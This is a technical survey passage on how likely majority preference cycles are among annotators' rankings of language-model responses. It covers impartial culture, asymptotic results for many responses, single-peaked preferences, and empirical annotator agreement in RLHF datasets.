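In both models, the chance of having no winner doubles between three responses and four. May (1971), in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting*, noted that under IC it doubles exactly, whatever the number of annotators. At least for odd numbers, this follows from the counting argument above. Let W be the probability that three responses have a Condorcet winner, so that A beats both B and C with probability W/3. If we add a fourth response, D, the probability that A's margins over B, C and D are all positive is (3 × W/3 − 1/2)/2, or (W − 1/2)/2. Since all four responses have the same chance of winning, a Condorcet winner exists with probability 4 × (W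 − 1/2)/2 = 2W − 1. The chance of having none is therefore 2 − 2W, twice the 1 − W for three responses.

Smaller groups have lower rates here too. With eight responses, the chance of no Condorcet winner under IC is 27.1 percent for three annotators and 41.5 percent for a very large group. Fishburn and colleagues proved that for three annotators this chance rises with every added response, but they expected proofs for larger groups to be extremely difficult.

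### Cycles at the top and cycles lower down

The chance of having no Condorcet winner covers only cycles at the top, with no single response above them. It leaves out cycles that sit below a Condorcet winner. With four responses and no ties, the majorities can take four forms:

| Majorities among four responses | IC, very large group | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking | 73.95% | 37.5% |
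| A Condorcet winner above a cycle of three | 8.50% | 12.5% |
| A cycle of three above a response that loses to all | 8.50% | 12.5% |
| A cycle through all four | 9.05% | 37.5% |

Under IC, 26.05 percent of profiles contain a majority cycle, while only 17.5 percent have no Condorcet winner. With five responses, the chance of a cycle is 47.3 percent in Harrison-Trainor's numerical results, and nearly half of the profiles with cycles still have a Condorcet winner. A developer who needs only one best response can ignore a cycle below the winner, but a developer who fits rewards to all the responses can't, because any rewards will contradict at least one majority in every cycle.

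Shared rankings also make cycles less likely when there are four responses. There are 24 possible full rankings and 24 possible arrangements with a cycle through all four responses. With separate groups, each of these 48 outcomes has a probability of 1.56 percent. Under IC, each full ranking has a probability of 3.08 percent, and each arrangement with a four-way cycle has a probability of 0.38 percent.

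Harrison-Trainor explains this by splitting the margins into two parts. One part comes from giving each response a score and subtracting the scores in each pair. The other part is circular and adds nothing to any response's total margin over its rivals. With K responses, random rankings produce K + 1 times as much variance in each score-like direction as in each circular one, so strongly circular margins are rare. For any pattern of majorities, we can also square each response's number of head-to-head wins and add up the squares. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that patterns with a higher sum are more likely, which is true in every case with up to five responses.

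As explained earlier, if no majorities tie, checking triples is enough to tell whether a dataset has any cycle. If there are ties, checking triples can miss a longer cycle. Suppose four annotators rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Majorities of 3 to 1 prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but A ties with C and B ties with D. The majorities form a cycle of four, but no three responses form a cycle. This can happen in datasets with an even number of annotators per pair, because their votes can tie.

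### A few annotators and very many responses

Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, but a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses for a small group of annotators to compare. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) uses RLHF to motivate studying the case where the number of voters is fixed and the number of alternatives grows.

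May proved the first general result for this setting. With any fixed number of annotators from three up, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists under IC tends to zero as the number of responses K grows. May also found that it falls very slowly when there are few annotators. For three annotators and large K, it is approximately

P(Condorcet winner) ≈ 2.78/√K

This approximation gives 28 percent for 100 responses and 2.8 percent for 10,000. It is accurate only for large sets. At eight responses it gives 98 percent, but the true figure is 73 percent.

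For more than three annotators, the speed of the fall remained unknown for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, settled it for every odd number. With n annotators,

P(Condorcet winner) ≈ C × K^(−(n−1)/(n+1))

where C depends only on n. The exponent is −1/2 for three annotators, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven, so a Condorcet winner becomes rare sooner in larger groups. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) describes this as a considerable improvement on May's bound for groups of more than three.

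May and Sauermann's results concern cycles at the top. Liu and colleagues add a theorem about cycles anywhere. Under IC, with at least three annotators and at least three responses,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂K)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of annotators or responses. The chance of avoiding every cycle therefore falls exponentially with K, much faster than the chance of having a Condorcet winner.

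For an odd number of annotators, the exponential comes from dividing the responses into triples that don't overlap. Under IC, the order of the responses within one triple is independent of the order within another. Each triple has at least a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none of them does is at most (17/18)^(K/3) when K is a multiple of three. With three annotators and 99 responses, this puts the probability of a cycle above 84 percent, even though it ignores triples that overlap. For four annotators, the same argument works with sets of four responses, which can form a cycle like the one in the example with ties.

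(Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others.)

In 1981 Colin Bell proved that with many voters under IC, the probability of a single cycle through all the alternatives tends to one as alternatives are added. Fey, in *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, studied majorities decided by independent coin flips, as when a separate group of annotators judges each pair. With many alternatives, the set of those that beat every other one directly or through a chain of victories almost always contains all of them. The uncovered set and the Banks set, which are stricter ways of selecting the best alternatives, almost always contain all of them too. Choosing the alternative with the most head-to-head wins leaves fewer candidates, but Fey warns that in a large set the winner's lead over the runner-up is usually very small relative to the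 number of alternatives.

These limits are of little use for a dataset with four responses per prompt. With four responses, majority preferences under IC form a full ranking in almost three quarters of profiles, even when the group is very large.

### Impartial culture is not the worst case

Gehrlein and Lepelley treat the IC probabilities as a rough upper bound and write that nobody ever intended them as estimates for real votes. If a paradox is rare even when no candidate has an advantage, it should be rarer still in practice. For three candidates and a very large electorate, IC does have the highest probability of a cycle among all distributions in which each ranking is as likely as its reverse.

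The bound fails without such a balance. Sauermann considers a distribution that gives equal probability to K rankings, which follow the same circular order but start at different responses. With three responses, these are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three annotators form a cycle if they draw three different rankings, which happens with probability 6/27, or 22 percent, four times the rate under IC. As the group grows, about two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A, so the probability of a cycle approaches 100 percent.

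Sauermann proves what the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner is for any odd number of annotators who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. The result disproves Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture (IC) gives the lowest probability. For three annotators ranking K responses, the minimum is (3K − 2)/K². With 100 responses, that is about 3 percent, compared with more than 25 percent under IC.

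For separate groups, 25 percent is the cycle rate when preferences are random, and a real population can exceed it. In the same example, if annotators are drawn at random from the three circular rankings and a different person labels each pair, each label agrees with the cycle A, B, C, A with probability 2/3. All three labels agree with probability 8/27 and all three disagree with probability 1/27, so a cycle in either direction has probability 1/3, or about 33 percent.

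## How structure in preferences changes the probability of a cycle

When some rankings are more common than others, the chance of a cycle depends first on the population the annotators come from. If most people in it prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, a large enough group of annotators will have the same three majorities, so it will have no cycle. A large enough group will also reproduce a cycle if the population's majorities form one.

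### What a large group inherits from its population

*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves this for three options. If the population's majority preferences are transitive, ties included, then either all three pairs split exactly evenly or some option beats or loses to both of the others. In the second case, that option has the same results in a very large sample. The chance of a cycle therefore falls to zero as the sample grows, because each option in a three-way cycle wins once and loses once. Under this assumption, cycles persist in very large samples only when all three pairs are exactly tied in the population, and among such populations they are most likely under impartial culture (IC).

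IC comes out on top because of the correlations behind the 8.77 percent figure. An annotator's three scores of +1 or −1 never all have the same sign, so the three products of two scores always add up to −1. If all three pairs tie in the population, the three correlations therefore add up to −1 as well, and for a very large group

P(cycle) = 1/4 + (1/2π) · [arcsin(ρ₁) + arcsin(ρ₂) + arcsin(ρ₃)]

The sum in brackets is largest when each correlation is −1/3, as under IC.

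The theorem also covers annotators who rank some responses as equal, as many rating scales allow. Tsetlin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which every ranking, with or without ties, was equally likely. With about a million voters and three candidates, the cycle rate was 5.6 percent.

For three options and strict rankings, any departure from IC lowers the probability of a cycle in very large samples, unless the population is itself cyclic. The paper that proves this conjectures the same for any number of options, but describes a rigorous proof as seemingly intractable.

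*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) gives the exact condition for a majority cycle among three options, using a test due to Nicholas Miller. Two annotators with exactly opposite rankings together add nothing to any majority margin, so the test removes such pairs until none are left. At most three kinds of ranking remain. The majorities form a cycle if and only if three kinds remain, they are rotations of one another (such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), and each is held by less than half of the remaining annotators.

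List then applies the test to the population's proportions. As the group grows, the chance of a cycle tends to zero if the proportions clearly fail the test and to one if they pass it. IC lies on the border between these cases because each ordering is as common as its reverse, so the two cancel out. Starting from IC, moving even a tiny share of people from C, A, B to A, B, C makes the chance tend to zero. List considers zero the more typical outcome, partly because the conditions for it are looser and partly because observers have found few cycles in real votes.

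However, the probability of a cycle may approach its limit only in very large groups. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half of people hold the ranking A, B, C, while the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B. The population's majorities form the ranking A, B, C, but A leads C by so little that C often beats A in a sample. In a fairly large group, this produces a cycle. If 50.2 percent of the population hold A, B, C, the probability of a cycle is 48 percent for a group of 101 annotators and about 0.003 percent for a million.

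### When annotators differ from one another

So far, every annotator has drawn a ranking from the same distribution. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) drops this assumption. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks a distribution for each annotator from a given set to make a cycle as likely as possible, and the annotators then draw their rankings independently. Every distribution in the set must give every ranking at least some minimum chance.

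With the number of responses fixed, if no mixture of the distributions has a majority cycle, counting cycles that include ties, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially with the number of annotators, whatever the adversary picks. If some mixture does have such a cycle, the adversary can keep the chance above some positive level in arbitrarily large groups.

If an annotator's underlying ranking can be anything and the noise around it treats all responses alike, an adversary can choose a mixture of annotators that is exactly impartial culture (IC). Every pair of responses then ties, and the probability of a cycle need not vanish as the group grows. Noise alone therefore can't rule out cycles in large groups, and there must also be some limit on what kinds of annotators exist.

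Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, warn that guarantees of this type may need enormous numbers of voters if noise rarely reverses a ranking completely, which they consider the realistic case. Their main example is the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor φ for each swap of neighbours that separates it from a reference ranking. With nine responses and φ = 1/2, the complete reversal is 36 swaps away, so it is about 69 billion times less likely than the reference ranking.

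They also show that noise does not eliminate violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For each rule they studied that can violate IIA, the profiles where it does so form large connected regions, and a small random change to a profile deep inside one of these regions rarely moves it outside. A population can therefore have a cycle rate close to zero while a rule such as Borda still violates IIA.

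### Opposed factions, rotated factions and noise

Suppose half of the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as under IC. But in any group with an odd number of annotators, one faction is larger and its ranking wins on every pair, so the probability of a cycle is zero. (The formula also gives zero, since the three correlations are 1, −1 and −1.) So we can't work out a cycle rate from how evenly annotators split on each pair.

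The probability of a cycle is very different when the population consists of three factions with rotated rankings, as in Sauermann's example. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such factions to compare training methods, mainly in the case where each faction is less than half of the population. The table shows how often a random group of annotators has a cycle when each annotator ranks all three responses.

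| Population | 3 annotators | 5 | 9 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal factions, opposite rankings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three equal factions, rotated rankings | 22% | 37% | 57% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Rotated rankings, held by 60%, 20% and 20% | 14% | 20% | 23% | 15% | 2% |

In the last row the largest faction is a majority, so the population has no cycle and the probability eventually falls to zero as the groups get larger. It rises first because a cycle requires members of all three factions, and groups of three often leave one out.

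Cycles can also appear when everyone agrees about quality. Suppose A's reward is 0.62 higher than B's, and B's is 0.62 higher than C's. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a 65 percent chance that an annotator prefers A to B, 65 percent for B over C and 77.5 percent for A over C. If a different person labels each pair, the labels can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C and C over A has probability 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.225, or 9.5 percent.
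- B over A, C over B and A over C has probability 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.775, also 9.5 percent.

The total is 19.0 percent. With several labels per pair, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the majority picks the better response, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

| Labels per pair | Majority is right on A–B (same for B–C) | Majority is right on A–C | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 19.0% |
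| 3 | 71.8% | 87.1% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 92.1% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

With one label per pair, the rate is not far below the 25 percent expected from coin flips. In a sample of 200 separate triples, the difference is only about two standard errors, so it is hard to tell the two rates apart in a dataset of single labels.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) attributes cycles in the comparisons of AI judges to random errors of this kind. Collecting more labels on the same triples is one way to test whether this is also true of human annotators. If the cycles come from noise around a shared scale, most of them will disappear, but if they come from three rotated factions of similar size, they will become more common.

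### When responses lie along one axis

Suppose three responses differ only in length, and each annotator has a favourite. An annotator who likes the short response best also prefers the medium one to the long one, while an annotator who likes the medium one best may order the other two either way. Such preferences are called single-peaked because they decline on both sides of the favourite. This means that nobody ranks the medium response last, which leaves four of the six possible rankings.

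The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if all annotators are single-peaked along the same axis. Suppose the axis is response length, and an odd number of annotators are ordered by the length of their favourite response. The middle annotator's favourite beats every longer response, because this annotator and everyone on the shorter side prefer it. It beats every shorter response for the same reason. If we remove this winner, the remaining responses still lie along the axis, so we can repeat the process until we have a full ranking. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that with an even number of annotators, ties can break transitivity, but strict majorities still can't form a cycle.

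*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies Black's result to AI benchmarks, treating performance metrics as voters and models as candidates. If the number of metrics is odd and their rankings of the models are single-peaked, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Single-peakedness is a special case of value restriction, which Amartya Sen described in 1966. Value restriction requires that every triple of responses include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. It prevents cycles because any two majorities share at least one annotator. If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, some annotator must rank them A, B, C. If a majority also prefers C to A, completing a cycle, the same reasoning means that some annotator ranks them B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. Together, these three annotators put every response in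 every place, which violates value restriction. *A family of Condorcet domains that are single-peaked on a circle* (2023) shows that the guarantee can fail if the axis is a circle instead of a line.

Real annotators will rarely satisfy such a condition without exception, but the test List uses shows that a cycle can be ruled out even when some don't. If B is the middle response, the rankings that break the pattern are A, C, B and C, A, B. A cycle in one direction requires C, A, B to be more common than its reverse, B, A, C, and a cycle in the other direction requires A, C, B to be more common than B, C, A. So there is no cycle as long as each exceptional ranking is rarer than its reverse, which puts the middle response first.

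For example, suppose 35 percent of people rank the responses A, B, C and 35 percent rank them C, B, A. Another 20 percent put B first and 10 percent put B last, with each group split evenly over the order of A and C. The 10 percent who put B last break the pattern, but three randomly chosen annotators still have only a 2.1 percent chance of producing a cycle, compared with 5.6 percent under IC. The chance approaches zero as the number of annotators grows.

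A single axis must still account for most of what annotators care about. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) gives the example of voters who judge candidates by both their left-right position and how amicable they seem, so their preferences need not be single-peaked. Studies cited in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) found that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a common axis, but annotators who judge independently, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, don't have that discussion.

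*Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) shows that incomplete rankings can also produce a cycle, even if each could be completed to be single-peaked on the same axis. Suppose two annotators rank the responses B, A, C, one ranks them A, C, B, and two put C first without comparing A and B. All five rankings fit an axis with A in the middle. But B beats A by 2 to 1, A beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats B by 3 to 2.

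### Adding annotators or adding responses

With a transitive population and no exact ties, cycles become rarer as the number of annotators grows. A theorem by Liu and colleagues about the Luce model seems to conflict with this. In that model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place in the same way from the remaining responses.

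Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with weight a beats one with weight b with probability a/(a+b), and the reward is the logarithm of the weight. The population's majorities therefore follow the weights and never form a cycle. But with at least three annotators, the chance of avoiding every cycle falls exponentially as responses are added, as it does under IC, provided that all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. How fast it falls now depends on these bounds and on the number of annotators.

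For three annotators, we can calculate the probability that responses with weights a, b and c form a cycle exactly:

P(cycle) = 12(abc)² / [(a+b+c)³ (a+b)(b+c)(a+c)]

The probability that a triple of responses forms a cycle is 1/18 if the weights are equal, as under IC, and smaller if they are not. With the rewards from the noise example, it is 2.9 percent. If no weight is more than twice another, it is at least 1/24. In that case, 51 responses, which can be divided into 17 non-overlapping triples, have a more than 50 percent chance of containing at least one cycle. With 300 responses, the chance is more than 98 percent. Differences in quality make each triple less likely to form a cycle, but a large set contains so many triples that at least one cycle is still almost certain.

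The explicit bound in Liu and colleagues' proof is much more conservative, and it weakens quickly as annotators are added. If no weight is more than twice another, the bound guarantees a 50 percent chance of a cycle only when there are at least about 29,000 responses with three annotators, or about 17 million with five.

Far fewer responses are enough in practice, even for large groups, because many responses in a limited range of quality must include some near-ties. If we divide the reward range of 300 responses with the same two-to-one limit into 70 narrow bands, at most 50.25 percent of the population prefers the better of two responses in the same band. Even 10,001 annotators can't reliably detect such a small lead, so three responses from the same band form a cycle almost as often as under IC. The chance of at least one cycle among the 300 is over 95 percent.

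Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences accurately. In the Luce model, that is true of the majorities among the annotators whom the developers happened to recruit, but rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights match the preferences of the whole population exactly. The cycles in the example with 10,001 annotators also involve responses that the population barely tells apart, so it matters little if a reward model gets their order wrong.

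The theorem shows that a cycle becomes certain as the number of responses grows while the pool of annotators stays fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) incorrectly describes the pool of annotators as growing. The table shows how the probability of at least one cycle changes in each case.

| Preferences | Three responses, ever more annotators | Three or more annotators (fixed), ever more responses |
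|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Tends to 8.77% | Tends to 100% |
| Luce model, unequal weights within fixed bounds | Tends to 0 | Tends to 100% |
| Single-peaked along one axis | Always 0 | Always 0 |

Training data with two to nine responses per prompt are closer to the case with few responses and many annotators, if the goal is to learn what the wider population prefers. But most pairs have only a few labels, so the observed cycle rate can be far from the rate that many labels would give. For example, if a prompt has four responses whose rewards are spaced 0.62 apart, and different annotators label each pair, the probability of at least one cycle falls from 44 percent with one label per pair to about 1 percent with 25.

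Results for a growing number of responses come closer to describing the full set that a language model could produce. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) extends Fey's result for coin flips to preferences that aren't evenly split. A single cycle almost certainly runs through all the alternatives in a very large set, as long as every voter's choice between any two of them remains sufficiently uncertain.

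Having many responses does not by itself make a cycle likely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's contrast between elections, which have separate candidates, and language models, whose possible outputs form a vast, structured space. The Luce model lacks this structure because it adds independent noise to each annotator's opinion of each response, even if two responses differ only by a comma. Annotators who cared only about length, and whose preferences were single-peaked, would never produce a cycle, however many responses they ranked.

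## Where annotators depart from impartial culture

Impartial culture (IC) assumes that all rankings are equally likely and that annotators are independent. It also takes for granted that annotators have complete and consistent rankings, that their answers express real preferences, and that the responses are distinct options. Real annotation violates all five assumptions. Some violations make cycles rarer than IC predicts, and others make them more common.

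### How often annotators agree

If a share p of people prefers the first of two responses, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Under IC, p is one half for every pair, so the agreement rate is 50 percent.

People who compare chatbot responses usually agree more often than they would under impartial culture. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80 percent agreement between people on 300 pairs of responses, above the 60 to 75 percent it cites for comparison. Without ties, a split of 89 to 11 on every pair would produce about 80 percent agreement, and a split of 72 to 28 about 60 percent. TaP's annotators could also call a tie, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

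Agreement on matters of taste can fall almost to the IC level. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0 percent of the time. The average majority was 65.2 percent, close to the roughly 66 percent that coin flips would give with seven annotators per pair.

Other studies report kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for three people who judged 400 pairs of responses in dementia care, and 0.78 for an easier set of comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol. Their kappa was 0.71, and all three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items.

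Choices among more than two responses are also lopsided. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their favourite of four responses to everyday prompts. One was Llama 3.3's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time, Italians 53 percent, the French 51 percent, Brazilians 45 percent and Indians 35 percent. Under IC, each response would be chosen 25 percent of the time. On any prompt where more than half of the people share a favourite, that response is the Condorcet winner, however they rank the other three.

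Cycles are usually less likely when some rankings are more common than others, but an agreement rate can't confirm that they are. If three equal factions rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, every pair splits two to one and the majority preferences form a cycle. The agreement rate is then 55.6 percent, almost exactly the rate for persuasive arguments. It is also 55.6 percent in a population whose two-to-one majorities form a ranking instead of a cycle.

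A triple with average agreement above 66.7 percent can't have a majority cycle in the population. A strict ranking supports at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three majority shares add up to at most 200 percent. Under that limit, agreement is highest when one majority is unanimous and the other two are barely above half, which gives an average of (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or 66.7 percent. TaP's figure is well above 66.7 percent, but it is an average over unconnected pairs, so agreement could still be low in some triples.

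### Shared guidelines and different backgrounds

Annotators on the same project usually read the same guidelines, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* counts as part of "ballot design". Suppose each of three annotators has a chance s of simply adopting the ranking that the guidelines favour, and otherwise ranks the three responses at random. Then

P(cycle) = (1−s)² (1+2s) / 18

The probability of a cycle is the IC value of 5.56 percent at s = 0 and half that at s = 1/2. Every ranking may still be equally common across many prompts, since the guidelines favour different responses each time. But the annotators are no longer independent, and this alone makes cycles rarer.

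Giving annotators the same instructions does not remove differences between groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and gave them the same definitions of toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on all five qualities, producing 27,375 ratings.

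- Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did.
- Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44 percent more so than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6 percent less helpful than younger people did.

(These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds and not points on the scale.)

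People within each of these groups often disagreed with one another. On toxicity, agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall, people gave the same response different ratings in 85.3 percent of cases, but that figure counts even a one-point difference, and three people choosing at random from a five-point scale would differ 96 percent of the time.

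The results also don't show that the groups would rank responses differently. Participants rated one response at a time, and a group that finds every response slightly less toxic than another group does will still put them in the same order.

Cycles become possible when groups care about different qualities and those qualities conflict. Ali and colleagues found some conflict of this kind. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 percent as toxic. A hypothetical example has three responses with the following strengths.

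| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Low toxicity | B | C | A |
| Emotional awareness | C | A | B |

If annotators split into equal thirds, each judging mainly by a different quality, they form three rotated factions, and a large group will almost certainly produce a cycle. Guidelines that tell everyone which quality comes first would prevent the cycle. The survey doesn't show how much weight people give each quality, so we can't tell from it whether real annotators divide this way.

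### Pairs instead of rankings

Impartial culture assumes that every annotator has a complete ranking, but in many datasets no annotator has supplied one. Zhang and colleagues list only one annotator per prompt for two widely used datasets: PRISM, a set of conversations that 1,500 people held with language models, and Anthropic's HH. A single annotator can't form a group majority, so any analysis of cycles has to combine different prompts or predict the missing preferences.

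Annotators may also lack a strict ranking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people comparing pairs of conversations with an AI assistant marked the two as equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. Many interfaces don't allow ties, so annotators who see no difference have to pick one.

Forced choices of this kind raise the cycle rate. Someone who is indifferent between three responses and flips a coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. An odd-sized group of such people also has a 25 percent chance of a majority cycle, whether the same people judge all three pairs or a separate group judges each pair.

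The following populations all split 50–50 on every pair, yet their cycle rates differ greatly. The percentages are for large groups with an odd number of annotators.

| Population | Same group judges all three pairs | Separate groups judge each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 0% | 25% |
| Impartial culture | 8.77% | 25% |
| Everyone is indifferent and has to choose | 25% | 25% |

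When separate groups judge each pair, the labels look the same in all three cases. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that each annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style. Suppose half of the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with opposite signs. If an annotator of the first type prefers a response with probability q, one of the second type prefers it with probability 1 − q, so the average is one half whatever the weights are. Even with infinitely many annotators, one comparison from each isn't enough to identify which types exist.

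They show that asking each person to choose a favourite from three responses can solve the problem. In the table's first population, nobody would choose B, whereas a third would under IC. The general proof assumes the weighted-sum model and sufficiently varied responses.

Another solution is to collect more than one label from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical estimation methods can't recover the variance between annotators from anonymous comparisons, but that two labels per person are enough. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a simple formula for the case where annotators judge the same pair twice:

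lasting disagreement = 2 × (chance that two annotators disagree − chance that one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer)

If half of the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, two annotators disagree 50 percent of the time but nobody changes their answer when asked again, so lasting disagreement is 1. If everyone is undecided, two annotators still disagree 50 percent of the time, but each also changes their own answer 50 percent of the time, so lasting disagreement is 0. It is also 0 if everyone considers the responses equal and has to guess, and only a tie option can distinguish this case from indecision. The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so it fails if they remember what they chose.

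Repeating a pair doesn't distinguish opposed factions from impartial culture, because annotators have firm views in both cases. To tell them apart, the same people have to judge different pairs from one triple. With opposed factions, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while under impartial culture only one in three does.

### Answers without a preference

Some annotators may have no stable preference, even when they give a clear answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM annotator who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When one person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases, though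 these cases came from only three pairs of prompts.

To see whether such instability affects majorities, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that annotator's ratings drawn at random

A ratio of 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings of unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five, and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm about 13 points higher on average.

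It isn't clear what the 18.6 percent figure measures, but it may combine two tests. The appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half voted. Together these would be 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts. If the figure does combine both tests, removing the less consistent annotators flipped only about 11 percent of verdicts.

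The ratio may also penalise good judgement. A careful annotator who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones within a theme gets a high ratio, while one who gives the whole theme the same score gets zero.

A flipped verdict on a single prompt is not a cycle, but if annotators without a preference answer at random, their answers add to the labelling noise that produces cycles even when everyone agrees about quality.

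A shared habit instead reduces cycles. If annotators who have no preference always choose the longer response, their majority choices rank responses by length and never form a cycle. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't prove that annotators have real preferences.

### Responses that resemble one another

Impartial culture also treats responses as distinct, but developers often sample them from the same model, and even different models tend to give similar answers. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English responses matched only 41 percent of people's preferences on two dimensions of values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression.

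When the models generated four responses to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one emphasised security 30 percent of the time. Asking the models to write the four responses together and make them "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

Community Alignment, a dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. For most prompts, at least in the first turn of the conversation, one response was the model's default and the other three were deliberately varied. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how a group divides over the same responses.

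More varied responses should produce more cycles. Suppose a triple contains a response A and two near-duplicates, B and B′. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to B′, so if the same people judge all three pairs, the majority prefers A to both or to neither, and a cycle is impossible. Replacing B′ with a different response makes a cycle possible and may also bring out disagreements that didn't matter before. If the responses now differ in religious tone, caution and length, annotators no longer have a single axis along which their preferences could be single-peaked.

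When different people label each pair, near-duplicate responses cause preference cycles. If B and B′ are near-duplicates, the choice between them is a coin flip. If a share p of people also prefers a third response, A, to either of them, then one label per pair produces a cycle with probability p(1−p). That is 22 percent when two-thirds of people prefer A, and the probability is 25 percent when all three responses are near-duplicates. When responses are more varied, annotators have a reason to choose one over another, so fewer of their labels are random.

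Variation along one dimension can also prevent cycles. In the survey of 15,000 people, two of the responses to each prompt were at opposite ends of a value dimension and a third was balanced. People who favour one end will probably prefer the balanced response to the opposite extreme. If they all do, their preferences are single-peaked, which rules out a cycle among these three responses.

Variety should therefore reduce the cycles caused by random labels, which are probably the more common kind in datasets with one label per pair. But it could add lasting cycles if the responses differ in several respects.

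Community Alignment allows only a partial test of this, because its annotators chose a favourite from four responses without ranking the rest. Suppose three annotators choose A, B and C as their favourites. If their full rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle. If the second annotator's ranking is instead B, A, C, the favourites are the same but A is the Condorcet winner.

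| Assumption of IC | What annotators do | Effect on cycles | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings are equally likely | They agree on a pair 56 to 80 percent of the time and often share a favourite | Usually fewer | Strong that rankings are unequal, but moderate agreement is compatible with a cycle |
| Annotators are independent | They follow common guidelines, and their ratings vary with background | Fewer with common guidelines, more if groups have conflicting priorities | Moderate: the survey is large but covers ratings of single responses |
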